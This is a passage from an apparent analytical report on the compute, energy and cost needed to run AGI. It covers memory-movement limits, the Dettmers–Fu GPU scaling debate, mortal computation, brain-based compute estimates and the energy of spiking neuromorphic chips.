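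Ho and colleagues count only the short wires inside the arithmetic units, so moving data from external memory would raise the real minimum energy above their estimate. But they also exclude analog chips, optical connections and in-memory computing, any of which might use less energy than the estimated minimum.

### Moving a number and computing with it

Fetching a number from memory takes far more energy than calculating with it. The table uses figures that Ho and colleagues compiled from earlier work. The last row is the energy for one bit multiplied by sixteen.

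| Operation | Energy, picojoules | Compared with one 16-bit operation |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | 0.15 | 1 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 | 4 |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1 to 10 | 7 to 70 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 | 33 |
| Reading a 16-bit number from main memory | 80 | 530 |

These values vary with the hardware and the task. A neural network that serves one user does two operations with each weight it fetches, using 80 picojoules for the fetch and 0.3 for the arithmetic. If the network batches requests from a hundred users, the same fetch serves 200 operations, which use 30 picojoules. With about 270 users, the arithmetic uses as much energy as the fetch.

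Data movement limits speed in a similar way. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second but reads only about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory. To keep all its arithmetic units busy, it has to do about 300 operations for every byte it reads, which in this example means serving about 300 users at once.

Batching has limits. A language model keeps a separate record of each user's conversation and rereads it for every new word. Users cannot share those reads, so in long conversations reading memory becomes the bottleneck again. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, says batching also cannot reduce the delay below the time the chips need to read all of the model's weights, which they must do to produce the next piece of text. If the weights fill the H100's 80 gigabytes, this takes about 24 milliseconds. Pope adds that the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips is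 not getting much better.

These figures are the main physical argument for putting memory and processing in the same place, as neuromorphic and in-memory chips do. The energy such chips save in practice has to be measured, and the saving is smaller when the conventional chip processes a large batch.

### The dispute between Dettmers and Fu

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, bases a much broader argument on the physical limits on moving data. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) complains that people discuss AGI as an abstract idea and forget that computation is physical. He also defines AGI more broadly than this report does, as covering everything humans can do, including physical work, and he expects robots to have little economic effect.

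Dettmers argues that to process information, a computer has to bring distant data together and combine them. Smaller transistors make the combining more efficient but help much less with moving the data. He gives the example of caches, small memories on a chip that hold data the processor will soon need. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest but are slower because they are further from the processor. He writes that a manufacturer could easily build a chip with 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ FLOP/s) of arithmetic but could not supply it with data.

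He also says that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. This is too strong for energy, which grows only in proportion to length in the wire formula. The delay of a simple wire does grow with the square of its length, because a longer wire has both more resistance and more capacitance.

The second step is that GPUs have run out of easy gains. According to Dettmers, their performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and later progress came from features that manufacturers could add only once: special circuits for matrix multiplication, faster memory, and lower precision. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data the chip must move for each number and can double its speed, and going from 8 to 4 can do the same again. Dettmers, who is known for his research on low-precision models, concludes from that work that these gains end at about 4 bits. Beyond that, designers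 can only trade memory against speed. He expects improvements in how operators connect chips into racks to run out in 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers also argues that each equal step of improvement in AI takes several times as much computation as the last. If every step needs ten times the computation, and computation becomes ten times cheaper in the meantime, each step costs the same. If prices stop falling, the next three steps cost 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much as the last one. He expected this kind of scaling to last one or perhaps two more years. He does not think superintelligence could escape the problem, because it would face the same physics and diminishing returns.

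Even if every step of the argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* is correct, the conclusion in its title does not follow. Dettmers never estimates how much computation an AGI needs, so he cannot show that the remaining gains are too small to reach it. His argument is also about conventional hardware. One reader objected in a comment that he says nothing about analog approaches such as memristors, which are supposed to reduce the data movement he describes.

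Dan Fu, who leads GPU software work at Together AI, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. The largest training runs often use only about 20 percent of the chips' peak speed, and systems that run finished models often use less than 10 percent. Fu argues that better software, designed together with the hardware, could recover much of the unused speed, and he expects further gains from training at 4-bit precision. He also points out that the models people judged in late 2025 were trained on older chips, and that the largest clusters of new chips had not yet produced any models.

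Meta's training of Llama 4 Behemoth supports the 20 percent figure. Vladimir Nesov, a writer on AI training, quotes Meta's announcement that each of 32,000 GPUs achieved 390 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, and calculates that this was about 20 percent of the peak. The result also supports Dettmers's argument, because an H100 working at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak does about as many operations a second. The switch to 8 bits had doubled the theoretical speed without making the chips much faster in practice.

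Dettmers and Fu are largely describing the same problem. Arithmetic units often stand idle because data arrive too slowly, which Dettmers treats as a physical barrier and Fu as an opportunity for programmers. Fu is right that software can raise utilisation, but that gain also comes only once. Going from 20 to 50 percent would cut the cost of training by a factor of 2.5, and a perfect switch from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic would double that to a factor of five. Running a model leaves more room for improvement, since a rise from 5 to 50 percent is a factor of ten. Low utilisation also means that present costs may be higher than the cost formula suggests. The figure of $390 an hour assumed that each H100 runs at a quarter of its best-case speed. At 5 percent, the same system would cost about $1,960 an hour.

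Chips and models in 2026 have borne out parts of both positions:

- Dettmers was largely right about precision. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that most of the launch set-ups for DeepSeek V4, a large model released in 2026, already stored some of its weights in 4 bits and others in 8. Little of this gain remains for running models, though more may remain for training them.
- His claim that GPUs no longer improve meaningfully was too strong. Nvidia's B300 is over 50 percent faster at 4-bit arithmetic than the B200, according to SemiAnalysis. But this is extra speed at the lowest precision, and it helps only if the memory can keep up.
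- Fu was right about the lag. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a leading model of 2026, reportedly came from the Blackwell generation of chips, which Nvidia had presented two years earlier. Models kept improving through 2026, so the plateau that Dettmers thought he saw in late 2025 has not arrived.
- Prices have so far moved the way Dettmers feared. In a later interview, which LinearB published, he suggested that AI could become more expensive as efficiency gains run out, and H100 rents did rise during 2026. Strong demand could explain that rise just as well.

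By January 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. On The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), the two agreed that AI agents were already useful for serious work. Dettmers had by then disclosed that an AI model wrote more than 95 percent of the text of his essay from his dictation.

If Fu's software gains cut costs tenfold, the $390-an-hour system would cost $39 an hour, and a modest further improvement would bring it below the $25 threshold. The same gains would make little difference for a system a thousand times larger.

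### Mortal computation and the value of copies

A digital chip uses energy to force every signal to a clean zero or one, and its manufacturer spends money to make every chip behave identically. Together, these let the same program run on any of the chips. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggests that a machine that learns might need neither. It could use low-power analog circuits and learn to exploit the peculiarities of its own hardware, which would save some of the energy but give up the ability to run the same program on any chip.

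The difficulty comes from the small differences between devices that Jaeger pointed out. Suppose a network stores its weights as the settings of a million tiny resistors. Some will conduct slightly too well and others not well enough, and training adjusts the rest to compensate. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that learning can compensate for such manufacturing differences, but that the network then fits only the device on which it learned. Settings copied to another chip no longer match, because that chip has different flaws.

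Hinton calls this *mortal computation* because what the machine has learned dies with the hardware. A digital model is immortal in this sense because its owner can load the weights onto another chip if one fails. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) traces the term to a paper Hinton wrote in 2022 and notes that nobody has given it a constructive definition, so for now a mortal computation is defined only as one that is not immortal.

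Engineers can load the same weights into many analog chips if the chips' devices are uniform enough, or if they measure and correct each device's errors. The weights then aren't lost when one chip fails. But this extra precision uses some of the energy that the analog design was supposed to save. Digital neuromorphic chips avoid the problem because their weights are ordinary numbers that can be copied.

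A mortal machine can still pass on what it has learned if a newer machine is trained to imitate its outputs, but Hinton calls this process slow and painful. Digital copies of a model can share what they learn much faster. Thousands of copies can train on different data at the same time and then average their weight changes, so that each gains what all the others learned. Digital machines can also use backpropagation, the standard training method, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. Hinton says that it scales much better than any method yet found for analog hardware.

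Nesov estimates that training Llama 4 Behemoth requires 5 × 10²⁵ operations. At 390 trillion operations per second per H100, that is about 36 million H100-hours, which 32,000 chips can finish in 46 days. A system of a hundred H100s would need about 40 years. A mortal machine as fast as the hundred-chip system would take about as long unless it could learn from much less data, because it has no copies to share the work.

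Copying a trained model also spreads its training cost over all the copies. At the median reserved rent of $3.26 per chip-hour used earlier, Behemoth's 36 million chip-hours cost about $116 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. The table is based on each copy working for 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time human work, and also includes the lowest training cost that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate for an AGI.

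| Training cost | Share per hour, 1 copy | Share per hour, 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| $116 million | $11,600 | $0.12 |
| $700 billion | $70 million | $700 |

If only one copy runs, even the cheaper model costs hundreds of times a human wage, excluding electricity. With 100,000 copies, its training cost per copy is almost zero. The $700 billion model would still be too expensive with that many copies and would need millions.

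Training 100,000 mortal machines would cost $11.6 trillion if each had to repeat the cheaper training. Lower running costs could not make up for this at present prices. An analog machine that used no power at all would save only the $10 an hour of electricity that the hundred-chip system uses, or $100,000 over 10,000 hours. Unless the analog machine were also much cheaper to build, its training could cost only about $100,000 if it were to break even, less than a thousandth of what the digital model cost to train.

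## Estimates from the human brain

Ordinary chips could in principle run an affordable AGI if it needed less than about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Most estimates of what it would need start from the human brain, the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts. Published estimates of brain-equivalent compute, the FLOP/s a digital computer would need to match what the human brain does, run from about 10¹³ to 10²¹, and a few go higher. At the H100 rent of $3.92 an hour used earlier, an hour of work would cost 4 cents at the bottom of that range and $4 million at the top.

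### Carlsmith's four methods

For his Open Philanthropy report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to use facts about the brain to estimate the FLOP/s needed to match it.

The mechanistic method counts the events in the brain that seem to do the thinking, then asks how much arithmetic a computer needs to imitate each one. The event is usually a spike arriving at a synapse:

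FLOP/s needed = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

Carlsmith uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes a second and 1 to 100 operations per spike. Multiplying the low ends gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ends gives 10¹⁷. One operation is enough if a spike only adds the weight of its synapse to the receiving neuron's total, while 100 allow for more complex processing. Neurons can fire about 100 times a second, but the energy each spike takes keeps their average rate much lower. Sandberg (2016) points out in *Energetics of the Brain and AI* that an average above 3.1 spikes per neuron per second would take more energy than the brain uses.

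This count leaves out the chemicals that neurons release across whole brain regions, the current that some cells pass directly to each other, and any contribution from glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Carlsmith grants that some considerations favor a higher figure, but he finds the reasons for a lower one stronger.

The functional method takes the computing power a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. If a vision program running on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s matched a region that made up a tenth of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain would be 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does, and the retina, which scientists understand better, may not resemble the rest of the brain. He takes the visual cortex as weak evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s isn't much too low. He trusts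 the higher estimates based on some network models of retinal neurons even less.

The limit method uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper bound on the compute needed to match it. At body temperature, the Landauer limit is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit, so the brain's 20 watts can power at most 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If one floating-point operation can replace at least one erasure, matching the brain takes no more than 6.7 × 10²¹ floating-point operations a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, although several of the experts he consulted were confident in arguments of this kind.

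The communication method compares signal traffic inside the brain with that inside a computer. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly, and Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* cover both it and the Landauer argument. The research group AI Impacts uses a related measure, the number of connections a system can follow per second. According to Sandberg, the group estimated that the brain can follow about 10¹⁴ connections per second, a rate some computers were close to reaching in 2015.

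Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that matching it takes more than 10²¹. A single H100 delivers 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in practice. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses that figure as the benchmark for a human mind.

People who cite Carlsmith's estimate tend to omit its conditions. It assumes the right software, "which may be very hard to create", and as much memory and bandwidth as the arithmetic can use. It is also an estimate of how much computation would be enough. The true minimum could be well below that, because it is easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that nothing smaller would be. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

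Neuroscience is a weak basis for these estimates. Carlsmith describes a test by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, an old and fully understood microprocessor. They found plenty of structure in the data but could not recover how the chip processes information. With evidence this thin, experts' views depend heavily on their starting assumptions. Some assume a simple model of the neuron until they have to add detail, while others assume that all the biological detail matters until someone shows that it doesn't.

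### The case for 10²⁰ to 10²¹

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from an estimate by Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy. She assumed 10¹⁵ synapses, about one spike a second and one operation per spike. That gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which she sometimes raised to 10¹⁶ to be safe. They then make two corrections.

The larger adjustment is for the complexity of a neuron. An artificial network represents a synapse by one number, but a real synapse contains hundreds of proteins, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think it wouldn't need so much machinery if one number could replace it. Their main evidence is a 2021 study by Beniaguev and colleagues, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*. The team trained an artificial network to predict the signals of one pyramidal neuron, the most common kind in the cerebral cortex. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that this took about 1,000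 artificial neurons, hundreds of thousands of parameters and several days of training on a modern GPU, so they multiply the baseline by 1,000.

The other correction is for computation between firings. A neuron that stays silent has still had to "decide" not to fire, and it could have fired about 100 times in the second. Counting only the spikes, they write, is like estimating the size of a file by counting the ones. This adds a factor of 100:

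10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ × 1,000 × 100 = 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s

Both factors look too large. The baseline already counts about 10,000 synapses for each of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons, so replacing those 10,000 numbers with, say, 500,000 parameters increases the count by a factor of 50, whereas the factor of 1,000 is the number of artificial neurons. A direct calculation from the study gives 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, assuming 500,000 parameters per neuron, two operations per parameter, 100 runs per second and 10¹¹ neurons. Running the network every millisecond would raise this to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the bottom of their range.

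The baseline counts spikes when they arrive at a synapse, so it includes the inputs to a silent neuron. A neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second adds 10,000 inputs to the count every second, even if it never fires. The factor of 100 makes more sense as an allowance for conventional chips, which would have to update every connection 100 times a second, even when no spike arrives. Event-driven neuromorphic hardware would skip those empty updates, so this part of the estimate depends on the hardware as well as the brain.

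### Christiano's objection

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, disputed the whole approach in comments on the forecast. He argued that the computation needed to imitate a neuron in detail is a poor guide to how much useful work the neuron does. A synapse has to grow, repair itself and survive on little energy, and its proteins may serve those needs rather than computation. He also found it implausible that each neuron would do an enormous amount of internal calculation and then send out almost nothing. He could think of no useful task with that structure, and very few programs written by people have it.

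Christiano then compared the estimate with what machines can already do. AI systems match people on a range of visual tasks, but if a synapse is worth about a million artificial operations per spike, matching human vision should take millions of times more computation than anyone has ever used. He made a similar comparison for driving, supposing that it occupies a tenth of the brain. A tenth of the estimated 10²⁰ FLOP/s is 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 100,000 times the roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s he attributed to the computers in self-driving cars. If the estimate were a fair guide to what driving needs, those cars should hardly be able to drive at all.

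Christiano also checked the figure against the Landauer limit. If each operation erases 16 bits, 10²⁰ FLOP/s requires 1.6 × 10²¹ erasures a second and at least about 5 watts, a quarter of the brain's 20. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, the minimum would be 48 watts, more than twice what the brain uses. The brain therefore cannot be doing that much ordinary arithmetic, though a digital computer might still need that much to copy it. Christiano's complaint is that people confuse these two amounts.

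The forecasters denied that they think precise simulation is necessary. Their paper treats the brain figure only as a starting point, with an 80 percent chance that AGI needs computing power within four orders of magnitude of it. That range extends down to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so the disagreement is about where the middle lies. The evidence from working systems favors Christiano's view, at least for perception and control. It is less informative about long, open-ended work, where machines had achieved much less as of 2023.

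### Byrnes's gaming PC

The lowest serious estimate comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimates the hardware needed to run an AGI that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, about three years after people learn how to build one. This is more demanding than ordinary economic work. He gives a 75 percent probability that one gaming PC from January 2023 with an Nvidia RTX 4090 could run it at human speed, and an 85 percent probability that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

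Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate and lowers it. He uses 10¹⁴ synapses instead of 10¹⁵, because not every neuron is as well connected as the large ones in the cortex, and he assumes one operation per spike. He then argues that a programmer who understood the brain's learning method would write it directly for the chip instead of imitating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it would take far longer to do so by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. He estimates that writing the method directly would reduce the computation by perhaps a factor of 100, though he admits that he doesn't justify the number. Without this reduction, his upper bound is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s that an RTX 4090 can perform.

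Byrnes's estimate of memory is less secure. He guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which the RTX 4090 could read through 100 times a second. In corrections published in June 2024, he raised the figure to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised some 9,000 books almost word for word. He also conceded that he had not clearly distinguished the information a brain has learned from the larger capacity it may need to learn. He kept both probabilities, saying he had already allowed for errors of this size. But 100 gigabytes would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, and even if it did, the card could read through it only ten times a second.

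One commenter on the post estimated 10¹⁷ FLOP/s from the same 10¹⁴ synapses. Connections in the cortex are sparse, so a GPU working on dense matrices would have to process at least ten times as many entries, mostly zeros, 100 times a second. The commenter added that memory would be a tighter limit than computing speed, and that one such brain would need about 100 of the cards.

Byrnes responded by comparing the brain with the language model GPT-3. One forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10¹¹ operations. If that is roughly one thought, and a tenth of the cortex works for 0.3 seconds on a similar thought, the brain uses 3 × 10¹² operations, ten times as many. The commenter replied that GPT-3 had needed vastly more text to learn from than a person does, so the brain may be using its extra synapses to learn quickly. The discussion ended around this point, and neither could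 show that a pass through GPT-3 and a human thought involve the same amount of thinking.

Byrnes worries most that researchers will miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force. An AGI could then need far more computation than a brain.

### Krauss's ten terawatts

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss claimed, in a passage Sandberg quotes, that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts, around half of all the power humanity uses. Krauss put the brain's power use at 10 watts, which makes the computer a trillion times less efficient. Closing that gap would take 40 doublings of efficiency, or 120 years at one doubling every three years. He concluded that thinking computers would need an architecture bearing "little resemblance to current computers".

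Krauss did not say how much computation he was assuming, so Sandberg worked backwards. The average computer of the time used about 25 billionths of a joule per operation:

10¹³ watts ÷ (25 × 10⁻⁹ joules per operation) = 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second

That is higher than most estimates for the brain. Sandberg found only one in the same range, an early estimate by Thagard, who counted far more computing elements than neurons, possibly down to single protein molecules. Sandberg also notes that GPUs could already transcribe speech fairly well. Speech is a small part of what a brain does, but it is "hardly 10⁻¹¹ of a brain".

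Even if Krauss's implied number of operations is right, better chips would need far less power than 10 terawatts. At 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s per H100, 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second would require 400,000 chips. At 700 watts each, they would draw 280 megawatts, about 36,000 times less, before counting cooling and other equipment. A large data centre could supply that. Renting the chips would still cost $1.6 million an hour, so a mind that needed this much computation would remain unaffordable.

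Krauss was wrong about the size of the gap, but his three-year doubling time was closer to recent progress than his critic Sandberg's figure. Sandberg corrected it to 1.57 years, the historical trend, while Ho and colleagues found 2.7 years for recent chips.

Sandberg made a slip when he calculated how much computation the brain's energy allows. He gives the Landauer limit at body temperature as 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, but the limit, kT ln 2, is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 310 kelvin. The figures in the table use the corrected limit and keep his values of 20 watts, 100 billion neurons and 8,000 synapses per neuron.

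| Quantity | As Sandberg gives it | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit at body temperature, joules | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ | 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Most erasures per second in a 20-watt brain | 1.6 × 10²² | 6.7 × 10²¹ |
| The same, per neuron | 160 billion | 67 billion |
| The same, per synapse | 20 million | 8.4 million |
| Ratio to the operations in a detailed model of a synapse | 16.6 | 7 |

The last row compares the physical limit with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the currents through a cell's membrane and takes 1.2 million operations per second for each piece of a neuron. If synapses did that much computing, they would be within a factor of seven of the limit, and would exceed it if each operation erased more than seven bits.

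Another model that Sandberg cites gives a much lower estimate. In it, a network of simple neurons loses about one bit per neuron per spike. For the whole brain that is 10¹¹ bits a second, which would take only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts at the Landauer limit. The two models' estimates differ by about ten orders of magnitude, and both are compatible with the brain's power use of 20 watts.

Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan made a similar energy argument about superintelligence in 2023. They reasoned that semiconductor chips are orders of magnitude less efficient than brains, and that a superintelligence would have to outperform a population of brains, so it would consume more energy than an industrialised country has available. They thought imitating biology might avoid this problem. But the efficiency gap, and therefore their argument, depends on how much computation the brain is estimated to perform. If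 the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, an H100 matches it with 35 times the power, but if the figure is 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the chips need 14 million times the power.

### What brain simulations show

Neuroscientists have simulated large pieces of brain, and the hardware required depended heavily on the level of detail. A team using the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku modelled a whole mouse cortex with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the reference list of *CerebroSim* (2026). Fugaku can do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If the run used the whole machine, it used about 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, and a human brain at the same rate would need about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Simulating a human brain in real time would need more than that if the mouse simulation ran slower than real time. *CerebroSim* is a simulator for the LineShine supercomputer at a scale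 of 100 trillion synapses, the lower of the usual estimates for a human brain.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes feasibility studies on large GPU clusters that also approach human scale, using simplified neurons. The effect of simplifying can be calculated from two neuron models that Sandberg compares. Per millisecond of activity, the Hodgkin–Huxley model takes 1,200 operations for each piece of a neuron, while Eugene Izhikevich's model takes 13 for a whole neuron. The table applies both models to 10¹¹ neurons running at human speed on H100s. Its power figures cover only the chips, and its figures for the simpler model leave out synapses, which would add roughly another 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at one operation per spike.

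| Model of the brain | FLOP/s | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich model, once per neuron | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2 | 1.4 kilowatts |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, once per synapse | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 960,000 | 670 megawatts |

A single choice about how to model the brain can therefore produce nearly the whole spread of estimates, from Carlsmith's central value to the top of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range.

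Memory capacity and the connections between chips may be bigger obstacles than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues identify them as the main hardware bottlenecks at the scale of mammals. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) estimates that the weights of 10¹⁵ synapses would take up about a petabyte. At one byte per weight, they would fill the memory of 12,500 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, even if the calculations needed only one. Renting those chips would cost $49,000 an hour. Batching could spread this cost over thousands of copies, but running a single simulated brain would cost the full amount.

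Results from small animals give some support to modeling neurons simply. Zanichelli and colleagues describe Shiu and colleagues' model of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The model's neurons only add up inputs and fire, and Shiu's team fitted one number, a global strength for all synapses. The model still got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right. Those predictions mostly concerned two well-studied circuits, for feeding and for grooming the antennae, so they don't show that such simple neurons would work as well for the rest of the fly's brain.

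The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that computing power alone is not enough to simulate a brain accurately. The worm has 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Any laptop can run a simple model of that many neurons. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that newer models reproduce only specific behaviours. A map of connections doesn't show how strong they are or how chemicals change them. The designers of a human-scale simulation would likewise not know how to set most of its synapses, so it could not do a person's job even on the largest computer in the world.

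### Copying a brain and doing its work

Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a model that produces a brain's outputs by the same internal causes. An AGI needs only outputs good enough for its work, so its developers can leave out brain functions that don't contribute, such as smell or the control of breathing, and replace slow biological methods with fast digital ones. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. Simulating the billions of neurons active during that hour would take far more computation than sorting the list directly.

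An exact software copy of a machine can take far more computing power than an approximate one. In a December 2025 update, Byrnes gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful copy of the console struggled to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had a thousand times the original's clock speed. Less faithful copies had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. They needed a few patches and got some pixels wrong, but the games were still easy to recognize.

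An AGI could also need more computation than a faithful brain emulation. The emulation would inherit abilities that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, whereas AGI developers have to find or train those abilities themselves, and their version may be less efficient. Brain estimates therefore don't set a firm minimum or maximum for AGI. The brain shows that general intelligence can run on 20 watts, and the estimates suggest how much computation a reasonably good digital version might need.

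### Cost per hour

The table prices the estimates at the median on-demand H100 rent of $3.92 an hour, with 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s per chip. Power is 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. The table excludes memory and training.

| FLOP/s needed | Who or what points to it | H100s | Power | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's central value | 1 | 1.4 kilowatts | $3.92 |
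| 10¹⁷ | Top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 100 | 140 kilowatts | $392 |
| 10¹⁹ | The neuron study of Beniaguev and colleagues, multiplied out at 100 steps a second | 10,000 | 14 megawatts | $39,200 |
| 10²¹ | Top of the range from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 1,000,000 | 1.4 gigawatts | $3.92 million |

At this price, $25 an hour buys 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a little over six times Carlsmith's central estimate. To run for $25 an hour, an AGI that needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would have to become 16 times cheaper, which better chips and software could plausibly achieve together. If it needed 10²¹ FLOP/s, the cost would have to fall by a factor of 157,000. Ho and colleagues think ordinary chips have a 207-fold gain in efficiency left, which would cover only a small part of that reduction.

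## Measurements on brain-inspired chips

Engineers have now run neural networks, including small language models, on several neuromorphic chips and measured the energy they use. Arguments for this hardware usually start from the fact that the brain runs on 20 watts, but a chip that borrows some of the brain's design isn't necessarily as efficient as the brain.

### How a spiking chip computes one step

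Intel's research chip Loihi 2 is a typical digital design. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the chip as having 120 small cores, each with its own memory and room for up to 8,192 neurons. Each core stores the connection weights of its neurons and, for each neuron, a running total called the membrane potential. Time advances in steps, and all the cores must finish one step before any begins the next.

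The simplest artificial neuron of this kind is called integrate-and-fire. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, break its work into these operations:

1. A spike arrives as a short message from another neuron.
2. The core reads the weight of that connection from its local memory.
3. It adds the weight to the receiving neuron's total.
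4. It compares the total with a threshold. If the total has reached it, the neuron sends a spike and the core subtracts the threshold. Otherwise the total carries over to the next step.

Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and a neuron's total is 0.7. A spike through a connection of weight 0.4 raises the total to 1.1, so the neuron fires and its total drops to 0.1. If no spike had arrived, the core would not have read a weight or done an addition.

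The chip saves energy by skipping silent inputs. It also saves energy because a spike is either present or absent, so the core adds the weight and never multiplies. Keeping the weights beside the arithmetic circuits avoids energy-intensive fetches from external memory, but this saving doesn't depend on spikes, so a chip that does ordinary arithmetic can have it too.

Spikes also create extra work for the chip. A neuron that fires in three steps sends three messages, and the receiving core may have to read the same weight three times. Each message carries routing information as well as its single bit of content. In the model that Yan and colleagues use, the core also reads and rewrites every neuron's total at every step, even if no messages have arrived.

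### The break-even firing rate

A fair test compares a spiking network with an ordinary network that can do the same job. Yan and colleagues match each spiking network with a low-precision "twin" that has the same layers and weights. Over five steps, a spiking neuron can fire zero to five times, giving six possible outputs, which an ordinary neuron can represent with a 3-bit number. In general, T steps correspond to log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up.

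Moving these signals between cores accounts for most of the difference in energy. Yan and colleagues put the cost of sending a spike at 3.0 picojoules, based on Intel's first Loihi chip. An ordinary layer sends its numbers in a steady stream with no separate address for each, and they measured 0.25 picojoules per bit for that. For each input, the two layers therefore use

spiking layer: 5 steps × firing rate × 3.0 picojoules

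ordinary layer: 3 bits × 0.25 picojoules = 0.75 picojoules

The firing rate is the share of steps in which a neuron fires. At a rate of 2 percent, the spiking layer uses 0.3 picojoules, compared with 0.75 for the non-spiking layer. At 10 percent, it uses 1.5 picojoules, twice as much as the non-spiking layer. The two layers use the same energy at 5 percent. When Yan and colleagues include the energy for arithmetic, weights and neuron states, the break-even rate is 5.7 percent for a layer with 4,096 inputs per neuron.

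The rate falls quickly as the number of steps grows:

| Time steps | Bits in the ordinary twin | Weight precision | Break-even firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 bits | 29.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 8 bits | 12.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 8 bits | 8.2% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 bits | 5.7% |

Reading the neuron states has a fairly small effect on the break-even rate. It happens once per neuron per step, so it adds little energy per input when a neuron has thousands of inputs. Even with 64 inputs, the break-even rate drops only to 5.4 percent. Data movement matters much more, since raising or lowering its energy by half shifts the break-even rate to anywhere between 3.4 and 10.8 percent. If every spike triggered a read from external memory, at about 1,300 picojoules, the spiking network would lose its advantage.

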